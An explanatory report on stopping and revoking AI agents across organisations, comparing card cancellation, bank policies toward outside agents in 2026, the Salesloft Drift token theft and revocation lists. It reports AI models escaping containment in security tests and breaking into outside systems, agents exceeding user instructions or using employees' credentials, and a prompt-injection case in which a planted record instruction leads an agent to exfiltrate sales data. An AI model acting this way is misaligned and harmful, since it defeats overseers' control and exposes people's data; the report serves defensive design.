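# Kill switches and revocation for AI agents across organisations

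## How a payment card is cancelled, and what an AI agent lacks

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as payments, for a person or organisation. A kill switch halts a running agent or cuts off its ability to act. Revocation is narrower and means withdrawing a credential before its expiry date. A credential is a key, certificate or other data that the agent presents to show who it is or what it may do. Stopping an agent or revoking its credentials is not especially hard inside one company, which controls both the machines and the accounts. It is harder when an agent deals with several organisations, because each keeps its own record of whom it lets in and cannot see the others' records.

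Banks dealt with a version of this problem for payment cards. A customer who loses a card makes one phone call, and shops that have never heard of the customer or the bank then refuse the card. This makes card cancellation a useful benchmark for agents, but an imperfect one, because it still fails in some places after more than fifty years of work.

### A purchasing agent with four permissions

Suppose a small bicycle repair firm uses an agent to buy parts. The firm is the agent's operator, which means it runs the agent and is responsible for what the agent does. It has given the agent four ways to spend or commit money.

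- A card token. A token is a credential, usually limited in time and scope, that lets its holder use a service or a payment account. This one is a substitute number that points to the firm's company card, and card networks have begun to make such tokens specifically for agents.
- An account on an online marketplace for parts, which the agent enters with a key.
- A connection to the firm's current account at a second bank, through which the agent can read the balance and start transfers.
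- A stablecoin wallet. A stablecoin is a digital coin designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The wallet is in essence a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can sign payments with it.

The issuer is the organisation that grants a credential and can withdraw it. A relying party is an organisation that accepts the credential and acts on it. For the card token, the firm's card bank is the issuer and every shop that takes the card is a relying party. The marketplace is both issuer and relying party for its own accounts, as is the second bank for its connection. The wallet key has no issuer because the firm's own software generated it.

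Each payment also has a line of authority behind it, made up of people and software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides that line into five layers: the human user, the operator, the agent that plans the task, any sub-agents it starts, and the endpoint that carries out the action. The user and the operator can want different things, as when a mechanic asks for a carbon frame that the firm's purchasing policy forbids. The review argues that authority should narrow as it passes down the line, and that an endpoint should be able to trace each action back to a person who allowed it. Few of the documented deployments it covers do this reliably from end to end.

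### Halting, blocking, suspending, revoking

If the agent begins to order forty wheelsets a day, the firm can shut down the process, which stops the orders from that process. But all four credentials remain valid, so a second copy of the agent, a sub-agent on another machine, or a thief who had copied the keys could still use them.

The marketplace might notice the orders before the firm does and block the agent from its own systems. A block takes effect quickly and needs nobody else's agreement, but it doesn't affect the card token, which still works at every other shop.

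Suspension and revocation act on the credential itself. The card bank can suspend the token for a day while the firm finds out whether someone really wanted the wheelsets, and then restore it. If the bank revokes the token, it is permanently invalid and the firm must ask for a new one. Bank customers already know this distinction from their own cards. *The fault in our cards*, from Which?, explains that freezing a card temporarily stops payments, whereas cancelling makes the card invalid and the bank sends a replacement with a different number.

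Surapani and colleagues propose four lifecycle states for the agent as a whole: registered, active, suspended and retired. Registration creates a record with a unique identifier, an owner, an operator, an issuer and a list of the tools the agent may use. An active agent may exercise its authority, a suspended one temporarily may not, and a retired one never may again. They chose "retired" over deletion so that revoking an agent's authority leaves its record in place. If the firm erased the record along with the agent, nobody could later establish which agent had ordered the wheelsets or on whose authority, and the firm could deny the order.

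The scheme is a design recommendation, and it describes the agent's record, so if a firm only halts the process, the record still lists the agent as "active" until somebody changes it. The scheme also has to cover more reasons for withdrawal than a bank has for cancelling a card. A leaked credential resembles a stolen card, but the review also lists the end of the task, a change of model or prompt, the removal of a tool, corrupted memory and an unusual pattern of calls. In some of these cases, nobody has stolen the credential. An agent that the firm approved for reading a calendar may also gain access to payments through a new tool, without any change to its code. According to the review, adding such a tool should itself require fresh approval.

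### A cancelled card at the till

The ordinary case runs as follows.

1. The customer reports the loss, and the issuer marks the card as closed in its own records. It does not write to any shops.
2. Someone presents the card. The shop's terminal sends the card number and the amount to the shop's own bank, which the trade calls the acquirer.
3. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, for instance Visa or Mastercard. The network's computers identify the issuer from the leading digits of the card number and forward the request to it.
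4. The issuer's system looks up the card, finds it closed and returns a refusal.
5. The refusal travels back by the same route, and the terminal declines the payment.

When the bank changes its entry for a card, the card stops working at every shop that checks with the bank. The shop does not need a list of cancelled cards, previous dealings with the bank, or the reason the card was closed.

Before computers linked the banks, issuers had to send news of a cancellation out to the shops. In the American bank-card systems of the late 1960s, each shop had a floor limit, typically $50 for a general store, below which it could complete a sale without asking anyone. Above the limit, the shop telephoned its bank's authorisation centre, where a clerk searched a printed list of "hot" cards and then a binder of account sheets. If another bank had issued the card, the clerk put the shop on hold and rang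 or telexed that bank. Estimates of the average wait at the time ranged from five to twenty minutes.

For purchases below the floor limit, a shop could check a card only against warnings it had received by post. Banks sent postcards to merchants who seemed likely to see a particular stolen card, and printed bulletins came later. Q2, a banking-software company, describes the "warning bulletin" in its glossary as a weekly paper list of stolen, overdue and over-limit cards that Visa and Mastercard mailed jointly to merchants. A merchant who found a card on the list had to get authorisation before accepting it.

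The lists worked badly. A thief who took a new card from a mailbox could use it for a week or more before the issuer saw the first sales slip. This was an early example of an exposure window, the time between the event that should end a credential's authority and the moment a relying party refuses it. Criminals also learned the floor limits and kept their purchases under them. Shops often skipped the list because checking it in front of a customer might cause offence and lose the sale. They had some reason to check, since the rules let an issuer pass the loss to a shop if it could prove it had warned the shop about the card. But proof required a manual audit, and the processing centres were already struggling with their ordinary paperwork.

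In 1973 the organisation that later became Visa opened a computer network to carry authorisation requests between banks. It cut the time for a request to another bank from four or five minutes to 56 seconds. Shops still did not need authorisation for purchases below a set amount, called the floor limit, so most purchases went through with no check of any kind. Shops did not use the network for every sale until much later. In computing, issuers still publish lists of revoked credentials for relying parties to consult.

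### Where cancellation leaks

A contactless terminal can approve a small payment "offline", without contacting the bank, so a cancelled card may still work. MoneySavingExpert (2016) reported thefts on a Halifax customer's contactless card after he had cancelled it. The bank refunded him, paid him £6 for his phone calls and £100 for the distress, and told him he might remain exposed for an indefinite time. MoneySavingExpert (2018) found that such cards do eventually stop working, but that this could take months or even years. Visa, Mastercard and American Express said they were moving most transactions online, where the terminal contacts the bank.

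They seem largely to have done so in Britain. In *The fault in our cards*, which appears to date from about 2019 or 2020, Which? quoted Mastercard's estimate that about 1% of British contactless transactions remained offline, nearly all of them on transport. Transport for London works out a passenger's fare at the end of the day, when it knows how many journeys they have made, so it has no final amount to send to the bank at the gate. The remaining risk was modest because, from September 2019, European rules required banks to ask for a PIN after five contactless payments in a row or a running total above €150, and customers could claim refunds for payments made after a freeze.

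Sweden has decided to allow more offline payments. Since 1 July 2026, most adult cardholders have been able to use their physical card and PIN to buy food, medicine and fuel in shops during a break in data communication of up to seven days, according to *Offline payments*, a page from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. In the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), Governor Erik Thedéen defends the change as preparation for emergencies in a country that uses little cash. The trade-off is reasonable, but a terminal with no connection cannot check whether the issuer has cancelled a card since the connection failed. Anyone who designs a kill switch for agents will face the same choice between refusing everything when the check fails and accepting some revoked credentials.

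Card issuers also make that choice when the shop is online but the issuer is not. Visa then "stands in" for the bank and approves or declines the payment itself. Visa's *Smarter STIP* describes the traditional method as rules that the issuer defines in advance, to which Visa has added an AI model. The Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* reports that the practice is as old as Visa's processing network and covers every issuer on it. The 1973 system consulted a file of bad card numbers that banks updated from a terminal or by posting magnetic tapes. It could approve a cancelled card if the bank went offline before its update arrived. An issuer that finds this unacceptable can choose a stricter setting. *Stand-in Processing*, documentation from the card processor Paymentology, describes a basic mode that declines every payment when the issuer fails to answer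 and an enhanced mode that approves some of them on the issuer's criteria.

Updater services create a different problem, because the old card is cancelled but the authority to charge it can carry over to the new one. When a bank replaces a card, the card network can pass the new details to merchants that hold the old ones, so that payments such as subscriptions and insurance premiums do not lapse. These services include Mastercard's Automatic Billing Updater, the Visa Account Updater and American Express's Cardrefresher. Lipson, in *Beware the cancelled card loophole that can allow fraud to follow you*, a Which? report of August 2026, explains that if a fraudster has saved the victim's card in the fraudster's own account, that account also receives the replacement card's details unless the bank breaks the link.

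Banks normally break the link after fraud, but Lipson found several ways this can fail. Staff make mistakes, and one banking insider spoke of fraud teams under pressure to close a set number of cases an hour. UK Finance, the industry body, described cases in which the bank had correctly blocked both the payment and the update, but the merchant or a payment intermediary got round the block by processing the payment again. Customers can do little for themselves. When Which? researchers asked nine card providers to opt them out, only staff at Starling and Monzo showed that they already knew about the service, and only Monzo offered a process that the customer controlled.

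It is uncertain how common updater-related fraud is. Which? surveyed 2,079 people in March 2026, and of those who had suffered card fraud in the previous two years, 61% reported further fraud on the replacement card within three months. Lipson notes that not all these cases involve an updater. The 61% figure is weak evidence of how many do, since a criminal who tricked someone into giving up one card number may well do it again. Mastercard and UK Finance both called updater-related fraud low, but the report gives no figure from either.

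The banks' remedies differ, and the difference matters for agents too. After fraud, Monzo, NatWest and Starling take the replacement card out of the updater, so the customer has to retype some details. American Express, Lloyds, Nationwide and Santander block the merchant instead. UK Finance warned that if the thief and the victim both use Uber, a merchant block may also stop the victim's own rides.

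### What the agent is missing

Card cancellation depends on three properties. Each card has one issuer that can cancel it. Each card has one number, which every shop reads and which identifies that issuer. And the shop's request reaches the issuer at the time of payment. The leaks occur where one of the last two properties fails. Offline and stand-in approvals skip the check with the issuer. Updater services weaken the link between a card and its number by attaching the old number's standing permissions to a new one. No comparable leak affects the first property, a single issuer, which is the one an agent most plainly lacks.

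Taken one at a time, most of the credentials of the bicycle firm's agent behave somewhat like a card, so the agent looks better than this at first.

| Permission | Who can withdraw it | What the other side sees | Check at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token | The card bank | A token number | With the card bank, if the payment is online |
| Marketplace account | The marketplace | An account name and key | The marketplace checks its own records |
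| Bank connection | The second bank | An access token | The second bank checks its own records |
| Stablecoin wallet | Nobody can withdraw the key | A wallet address and a signature | No issuer to ask |

Three of the four have an issuer that can cancel them, but no organisation issued the agent itself. The bank that issued the card can say whether the token is valid, but it has no authority to decide whether the agent using the token should still be buying anything. Surapani and colleagues list who may vouch for an agent's role or abilities as one of the open questions for agents that work across organisations. Some stablecoin companies can freeze the coins at a given address, which would trap the money, but the key would still produce valid signatures.

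The agent also lacks a common identifier. The four organisations see a token number, an account name, an access token and a wallet address, and nothing in these shows that they belong to the same software. The review recommends a fuller identity record that names the particular running agent, its operator, the person who authorised it, its tools and the limits of its task, but observes that a service often receives much less. The service may trust the platform that sent the request without knowing which person is behind the request.

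The check at the time of use varies with the type of credential. According to the review, revoking a fixed key, such as the one that opens the marketplace account, is manual and irregular. Revoking the delegated tokens common in web services depends on how each organisation has set them up. Portable digital credentials, which an agent could show to many organisations, are the most like a card number, but the review describes their arrangements for trust and revocation as immature. It also does not establish how quickly one organisation would learn that another had withdrawn its approval.

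A cautious firm could avoid much of this by giving its agent the card token and nothing else. The agent's spending would then pass through a system that already has all three properties, although it leaks. This would work fairly well for an agent that only buys from shops that take cards. It would not cover orders on credit, bank transfers or suppliers who want stablecoins, and firms tend to adopt agents to hand over more of their work.

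Only the bicycle firm can currently connect all four permissions to one agent, and only if it kept a record. Surapani and colleagues define a "shadow agent" as one that can use an organisation's tools but that the organisation never registered. Such an agent may run on an employee's own permissions or on a shared key, and the services it calls may be able to identify only the key. If the mechanic who set up the purchasing agent used his own login and has since left, the firm may not know what to cancel.

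## Why an agent blocked in one place keeps working elsewhere

Six parties could stop some or all of what the bicycle firm's purchasing agent does: the mechanic who set it a task, the firm that operates it, the company that provides its AI model, a bank, a card network and a shop. The table assumes that the model runs on the provider's computers, not the firm's.

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What stays active |
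|---|---|---|
| User (the mechanic) | The task he set, and any connection he granted himself | The firm's other tasks and every credential the firm set up |
| Operator (the firm) | The process, and every credential the firm knows about | Copies and sub-agents the firm has not found, and orders it has already placed |
| Model provider | The agent's use of the model | All four credentials, which work with any other model |
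| Bank | The token or connection that this bank issued | The other bank's credential, the marketplace account and the wallet |
| Card network | Card payments on its own network | The marketplace account, the bank connection and the wallet |
| Shop (the marketplace) | The agent's account with that shop | The card token at other shops, the bank connection and the wallet |

The mechanic has the weakest switch. He can cancel his own task and disconnect any account he connected himself. Consumer assistants can make disconnecting an account fairly easy. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the technology investor David Sacks as saying that users of Muse, the personal assistant Meta unveiled in September 2026, can grant, limit and revoke its access to American Express. Revoking that access leaves Muse's other connections in place. The mechanic also has no control over the card token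 or the wallet, because the bicycle firm set those up.

The firm can do the most. It can halt the process, ask the card bank to revoke the token, delete the marketplace key and withdraw the connection to the second bank. Nobody can revoke the wallet key, but the firm can move the coins to a new wallet whose key the agent has never held. The old key then controls only an empty wallet. Each step has its own procedure, and the firm has to remember all of them.

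The model provider can stop the agent everywhere at once by closing the firm's account. The agent can then no longer decide anything, so its orders stop at the marketplace, both banks and every shop. But the provider issued none of the four credentials, so they all remain valid. The firm, or a thief with copies of the credentials, can connect similar software to another company's model and carry on. If the firm ran a downloaded model on its own machines, the provider would have no way to switch it off.

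A bank can cancel only what it issued. After the card bank revokes the token, the agent can still start transfers from the account at the second bank. Some financial firms build a kill switch for agents into the account itself. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Robinhood, an American brokerage, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these accounts hold separate funds, set limits and include a kill switch. The design is sensible because the limits cap the loss even if nobody uses the switch in time, but the switch covers only the customer's account at Robinhood.

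A card network can refuse the agent's payment token at every shop on its network, but it can't stop orders placed on credit or paid for by bank transfer or stablecoin. The marketplace can close only the agent's account there, so the agent can take its next order to another shop.

### The operator's own kill switch

The operator can reach furthest, so a lot depends on how well it has prepared. A full shutdown means stopping the process, revoking its credentials, finding whatever it started and settling the work it left unfinished. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, separates "recovery" controls, which limit the damage once a failure is under way, from "foundational" ones such as identity and logging, on which other controls depend. A kill switch is a recovery control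 in this sense, and it will work badly if the operator has not already recorded what the agent holds and what it has done.

Large companies are still working on this problem. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks tightened control of their own agents after an incident in July. During security tests, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several set up teams to look for similar weaknesses. The full text, published by Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, also covers the banks' review of their kill switches.

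Stopping the process is simple if the control sits outside the agent. A message telling the agent to stop only adds to its instructions, and one source concluded from what happened in July that written instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions. Banks are therefore separating their agents more firmly from passwords, activity records and critical security controls. They are also limiting how long an agent can run and how much it can do, which reduces the damage if nobody notices a fault straight away.

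Revoking credentials is easier for a bank than for the bicycle firm. Banks are bringing agents into the identity and access systems they already use, so staff can manage an agent's internal permissions in one place, whereas the bicycle firm has to deal with each issuer separately. Neither can rely on revoking an agent's own credentials if the agent has picked up somebody else's. Four sources said that banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using credentials assigned to a human employee. If a bank misses this, it may revoke everything it gave the agent, but the agent will still have the employee's access. The bank's records may also attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

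An agent can also set up things that keep working after it is stopped. The purchasing agent may have scheduled a weekly order for brake pads, obtained a second key from the marketplace or handed part of the job to a sub-agent on another machine. The same four sources said the switches that banks are reviewing would disconnect a malfunctioning or compromised agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. To do this, a bank needs a record of which systems the agent used and what it did there. One source added that the record should show whether a person approved each action. Banks are keeping these records where the agents cannot alter them.

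Unfinished work is probably the main reason people hesitate to use the kill switch. When the bicycle firm halts its agent, thirty wheelsets may be on their way and ten more awaiting payment, and somebody has to cancel, accept or return each order. A bank has more at stake, because if it shuts down an agent that checks payments for fraud, the payments keep arriving and somebody else must check them. According to one source, banks are testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. Without such a backup, staff have good reason to wait and see whether the agent is at fault, which lengthens the exposure window.

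The evidence for this is thin. The sources are anonymous, several details come from only one of them, and much of what they describe is review, study and testing. The story gives no example of a bank using such a switch on a live agent, or any figure for how long a shutdown takes.

### What American banks refused in October 2026

A bank's internal kill switch cannot stop an agent that a customer brings. The bank can only refuse to deal with it, as several American institutions did within about a week in October 2026. According to National Law Review, which compared their measures, they appear to have been responding to the launch of Muse, which raised the prospect of customers giving an assistant their banking passwords and telling it to manage their cash.

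JPMorgan Chase was the first bank to say it would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors this on 13 October, naming the agents Muse and Instinct. A spokesperson said that for now this meant any external agent acting for retail customers (McKay, 2026, *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*). Customers can still let an approved service such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, read their balances, but they cannot make transfers or pay bills that way. JPMorgan has given no date for direct access by agents.

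Citigroup set out a similar position on 16 October. It does not allow third-party agents to log in to a customer's account or transact directly on its digital platforms, though certain approved providers may read limited data.

The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as its clients, but it is more open to agents that use a channel it controls. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on a 15 October earnings call that some clients already trade through AI models and programming interfaces, and that this was growing. Schwab controls how these connections log in and does not let them move money. So an agent might be able to sell a client's shares at Schwab but not send the proceeds elsewhere.

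Wells Fargo chose not to block agents. Its new online terms, which took effect on 24 November, let customers use agents at their own risk and make customers responsible for what the agents do. The bank kept the right to limit or end an agent's access at any time.

Bank of America also restricted agents' access, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said it was working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Morgan Stanley began to block outside agents too. This looks precautionary, since a spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

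Only Schwab among these firms has given a count of blocked attempts, and accounts of it differ. McKay quotes Wurster as telling Bloomberg TV on 16 October that the weekly number was "in the tens and twenties" for "the big agents". National Law Review reported this as 10 to 20 a week, while PYMNTS wrote that Schwab was blocking Muse "dozens of times a week". Cohen reports that Wurster said in a speech on 28 October that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week.

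It is unclear from the October interview whether Wurster meant each large agent or all of them together. The later figure is for a single agent, so the difference may reflect growth over twelve days or only a different way of counting. Both numbers are small, and Wurster said this was because few clients want to hand over their finances. The numbers include only the attempts that Schwab detected, so an agent that passed for a client would be missing from them.

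There is little sign so far that customers have lost money. On 22 October Axios reported that banks had found agents operating inside customer accounts, and that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to go beyond their users' instructions. Two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that agents exceeded instructions came from Axios. IBTimes UK says the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, and Gulf News says no confirmed report shows a customer losing money from this activity. In many cases, customers had voluntarily given the agents their login details. A banking source told Reuters that such activity is not automatically unauthorised. The bank may still require customers to log in themselves or use an approved service.

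### Why a refusal goes no further

Suppose a customer uses one assistant for accounts at several of these firms. By late November 2026, JPMorgan would refuse to let it act in an account, and Wells Fargo would tolerate it at the customer's risk. If the assistant were Muse, it could also have an authorised connection to American Express. Even if JPMorgan had proof that the assistant was stealing, its refusal would not affect the other accounts, because JPMorgan did not issue the credentials for them and cannot withdraw them.

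If JPMorgan wanted to warn the others, it would have trouble saying which agent it meant. "Muse" is the name of a product that many people use, and a fault in one customer's assistant does not justify cutting off everyone else's. JPMorgan might know the session in which the agent misbehaved, but American Express could not identify the agent from that. Meta has said it is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help a bank notice agents, but it would not necessarily let two banks work out that they were dealing with the same one, or recognise it if it came back under a new name.

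Without a shared identifier, services can also miss misconduct that none of them sees in full. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, a blog post for the Cloud Security Alliance, imagines an agent with separate tokens for several business services, including HubSpot and Salesforce, which both hold customer records. An attacker plants an instruction in a HubSpot record. The agent reads it, then uses its Salesforce token to fetch sales details and sends them to an outside address. HubSpot records a routine read, and Salesforce receives a request with a valid token, so neither may have any reason to block the agent or warn the other.

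The problem is worse when an agent logs in with the customer's own password, because it gets all the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. National Law Review calls such an agent indistinguishable from the customer to the bank's systems, which is a little too strong, since Schwab and others evidently do catch some of them. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* describes a product from the security company BioCatch that looks for signs of an agent in a session, uses machine learning to judge whether it is malicious, and sends the customer a message asking whether they authorised it. If the customer says yes, BioCatch gives that bank approval for the agent, but the approval applies only to that customer's account at that bank. This description comes from BioCatch itself and doesn't include a figure for how many agents the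 product misses.

A shared password makes it awkward to withdraw an agent's access, even within one bank. The bank can cancel an agent's own card token separately, but changing a shared password also locks out the customer and every other tool that uses it. National Law Review advises banks that accept a customer's notice of revocation to make sure they can act on it. Staff should ask for the agent's name and provider, and the bank should be able to change credentials and reset the devices registered to the account. Otherwise the agent will still be able to log in after the customer has notified the bank.

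Often a bank will not know that a customer has withdrawn an agent's authority. Wells Fargo wants customers to withdraw that authority in time, keep proof that they did so and show it on request. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report, the bank says customers can grant and withdraw authority outside its systems, so it cannot always see when this happens. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised the case of a customer who can prove that they told the agent to stop, but whose agent carries on. The proof might settle a dispute afterwards, but it would not stop the agent from making a payment.

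The October announcements did not commit banks to telling other organisations about agents they had blocked, and it is not obvious that banks should have to. A blocked login may come from a thief's software or from a customer's well-behaved assistant that used a forbidden way in. Banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has warned that agents could move household money from current accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Amazon, which also has its own business to protect, blocks Muse and has sent demands to Perplexity over its Comet browser agent.

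If every other organisation copied such a block automatically, one company's commercial decision could cut a customer's assistant off from services willing to deal with it. Blocks stay local partly to avoid this and partly because the technology to share them is missing. Other organisations learn very little from a refusal unless it comes with the agent's identity and the reason. The reason matters because they should know when a customer has withdrawn an agent's authority, but have no use for one company's policy of not admitting agents.

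### The Salesloft Drift theft

An attack on an AI chat agent in August 2025 showed how slowly news of a compromised credential can spread, even when nobody disputes that it should be shared. Hundreds of companies use the agent, Drift, from the sales-software company Salesloft, to sort through potential customers. Each company had given Drift tokens for access to its Salesforce records. Attackers obtained these tokens and used them to copy data from more than 700 companies, according to Kolhe.

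The attackers stole credentials, and the chat agent itself did not misbehave. They did not need to control its conversations, and stopping the chat would not have invalidated the stolen tokens. Each company's system checked the tokens separately and found them valid. No company could see that the same intruder was using Drift's access at hundreds of others.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which Kolhe quotes, dates the activity from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, about twelve days after the earliest known use. Cloudflare, an internet-services company, did not hear about the breach until 23 August. Kolhe does not say when Google, Cloudflare or any other affected company cut the connection at its own end, so how long each company was exposed is uncertain.

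The data that the attackers took from Cloudflare included support cases, contact details and 104 API tokens, which are credentials that let one program use another. Revoking Drift's own tokens would not have cancelled those 104, so somebody had to find them in the exposed data and deal with them separately. During the three-day delay, Cloudflare did not know that it needed to look for them.

Kolhe, who works on agent security at the identity company Okta, argues that revocation across organisations is hampered by the lack of a protocol as well as by slow communication. Okta sells products in this area, so it has an interest in that diagnosis, and the dates only partly support it. A shared channel for warnings could have shortened the three days between Drift's revocation and Cloudflare learning of the breach. It could not have shortened the twelve days before the revocation unless somebody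 had discovered the theft sooner. Once the theft was discovered, Drift could withdraw its credentials at the source because the stolen access ran through one supplier, whereas the bicycle firm's agent has no single supplier behind all four of its permissions.

### Where an organisation's reach ends

How far a switch reaches depends largely on who has agreed to be bound by it. Reid and colleagues sort agent use into three tiers according to the minimum set of common rules that governs any two interacting agents. They wrote the scheme for interactions between agents, but it also fits an agent at a bank's login page reasonably well, because the question of whose rules apply arises there too.

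Under what they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system and can act on all of it. The purchasing agent and any sub-agents on the bicycle firm's own computers are in this tier, as are a bank's internal agents. Each organisation can stop its own agents without asking anyone, though it may fail to find them all.

In open environments, at the other extreme, an agent deals with strangers under no central authority, and each party has to verify the other or go without trust. If the purchasing agent pays an unknown seller's agent in stablecoins and the seller later suspects fraud, the seller can refuse the next payment but cannot report the agent to anyone whose decision would bind other sellers. Participants can voluntarily adopt shared standards, but an organisation that ignores them can still trade.

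An agent can end up in something close to an open environment even when the companies involved are well known. JPMorgan has a contract with its customer, and the customer has accepted Meta's terms, but these agreements do not by themselves give JPMorgan and Meta shared rules for what Muse may do in the account. When Muse tries to log in with the customer's password, JPMorgan can block it but has no agreed way to make Meta stop it. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy an agent, not on the agent's technical ability. The same assistant could run under tighter rules if it used an approved connection.

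Federated governance lies between these extremes. Several organisations accept a common framework, either by agreement among themselves or under the terms of a mediator such as a marketplace. Schwab's controlled connections are a small step towards this, because Schwab can set terms for an AI model that connects this way and close the connection without changing the client's password. But each member of a federation still governs only its own agents.

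In mid-2026, few organisations were deliberately running agents across organisational boundaries. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that most agents either helped staff internally or did narrow, tightly controlled jobs for customers. Consumers have moved faster, because they can approve an agent without asking a risk department. Some of their agents already use services that companies built for people. A bank or shop is therefore likely to encounter its first outside agents before it has agreed any rules with the companies behind them.

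Joining a federation would not automatically solve this. A marketplace's rules may allow it to expel an agent without requiring it to tell the agent's bank. When one organisation withdraws a credential, others can stop accepting it only if they have somewhere to check whether it is still valid, or if someone tells them it is not.

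## Status lists, online checks and short-lived credentials

To avoid accepting a revoked credential, a relying party can download a list of revoked credentials, ask the issuer each time someone presents a credential, or accept only credentials that expire so quickly that a revoked one soon becomes invalid anyway. In card payments, electronic requests to the issuer replaced printed lists. Web browsers also tried moving from lists to online checks, but Firefox has since gone back to a list, for reasons that also matter for agents.

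A status list would add little to the bicycle firm's four permissions, because every issuer already checks its own records. A list becomes useful when many organisations accept a credential that none of them issued. Suppose the purchasing agent also carries a signed file stating that it may buy parts for the firm, and dozens of shops accept it. The issuer's digital signature lets a shop confirm that the file is genuine and that nobody has altered it. But the signature stays valid after the issuer withdraws the file, so a shop that checks only the signature will keep accepting the file.

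### From revocation lists to CRLite

The digital version of the hot-card list is the certificate revocation list, or CRL, a file listing the serial numbers of the certificates an issuer has revoked. CRLs are best known from the web, where a website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate. A certificate authority issues this certificate for up to 398 days. If a thief copies the site's secret key a week after the certificate is issued, the authority has to revoke it, and the revocation has to reach every browser.

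CRLs grew too large for browsers to use directly. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, a post about revocation in Firefox, certificate authorities publish about three thousand active CRLs totalling 300 MB. A browser has to download them again to keep them current, and no browser downloads them all every day. Chrome instead receives a hand-picked selection of about 35,000 of some four million revocations, roughly 1%.

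A selection of revocations would be good enough if somebody could pick out the dangerous ones. Mozilla argues that nobody can do this reliably, because about half of all revocations come without a reason and some owners probably prefer not to mention a security problem. Mozilla competes with Chrome and has an interest in the comparison, but agents would present the same difficulty. A firm whose agent has gone wrong has little reason to say so, and a shop could not tell that revocation from a routine one.

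CRLite compresses the full set of revocations. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, so Mozilla can work out in advance which of them are revoked. The original design stored the results in a series of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact table that matches every item stored in it, but also wrongly matches some items that are not. Mozilla can check all the unrevoked certificates against a filter of revoked ones and store any false matches in a second filter as exceptions. Further filters correct the remaining mistakes until the series gives the right answer for every certificate in the logs.

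Mozilla put a version of the CRLite research project into Firefox's test edition in 2020, but it needed too much bandwidth for general use. A more compact, two-level design solved this problem, and Mozilla enabled it for all desktop users with Firefox 137. The browser now refreshes its copy every 12 hours and downloads an average of 300 kB a day, including a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. Downloading all the CRLs every day would take a thousand times as much bandwidth.

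Agent credentials have no equivalent of the public logs that make this possible. Without a complete record of what issuers have granted, nobody can find the good credentials that a filter flags by mistake. Firms may not want such a record, since it would show competitors how many agents each firm runs.

### One bit for each credential

A simpler list gives every credential a fixed place in a long row of bits. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted one version, *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets standards for internet protocols, has nearly finished another, *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026). By November 2026, the draft was with the editors who prepare IETF standards for publication.

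Looker and colleagues give an example with sixteen credentials, whose statuses fit into two bytes:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A 0 means valid and a 1 means revoked. Suppose the issuer gave the purchasing agent's credential position 6. The credential contains that number and the list's web address. When the agent presents the credential, the shop takes these steps.

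1. The shop checks the credential's own signature and expiry date. If either check fails, it refuses the agent without looking at the list.
2. It downloads the list from the address in the credential, or opens a copy it saved earlier.
3. It checks the signature on the list and makes sure the list itself has not expired.
4. It unpacks the list and reads the bit at position 6, which is 0, so it accepts the credential.

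If the firm withdraws the agent's authority, the issuer changes that bit to 1, signs the new list and publishes it. The file the agent carries does not change. A shop that still uses a saved copy of the old list accepts the agent until it loads the new one.

One bit per credential can't record both revocation and suspension. Looker and colleagues let an issuer use two, four or eight bits for each credential, and with two bits the value 2 means suspended. Longley and colleagues usually use separate lists for revocation and suspension. In their example, an employee's credential points to position 94567 in the revocation list and position 23452 in the suspension list.

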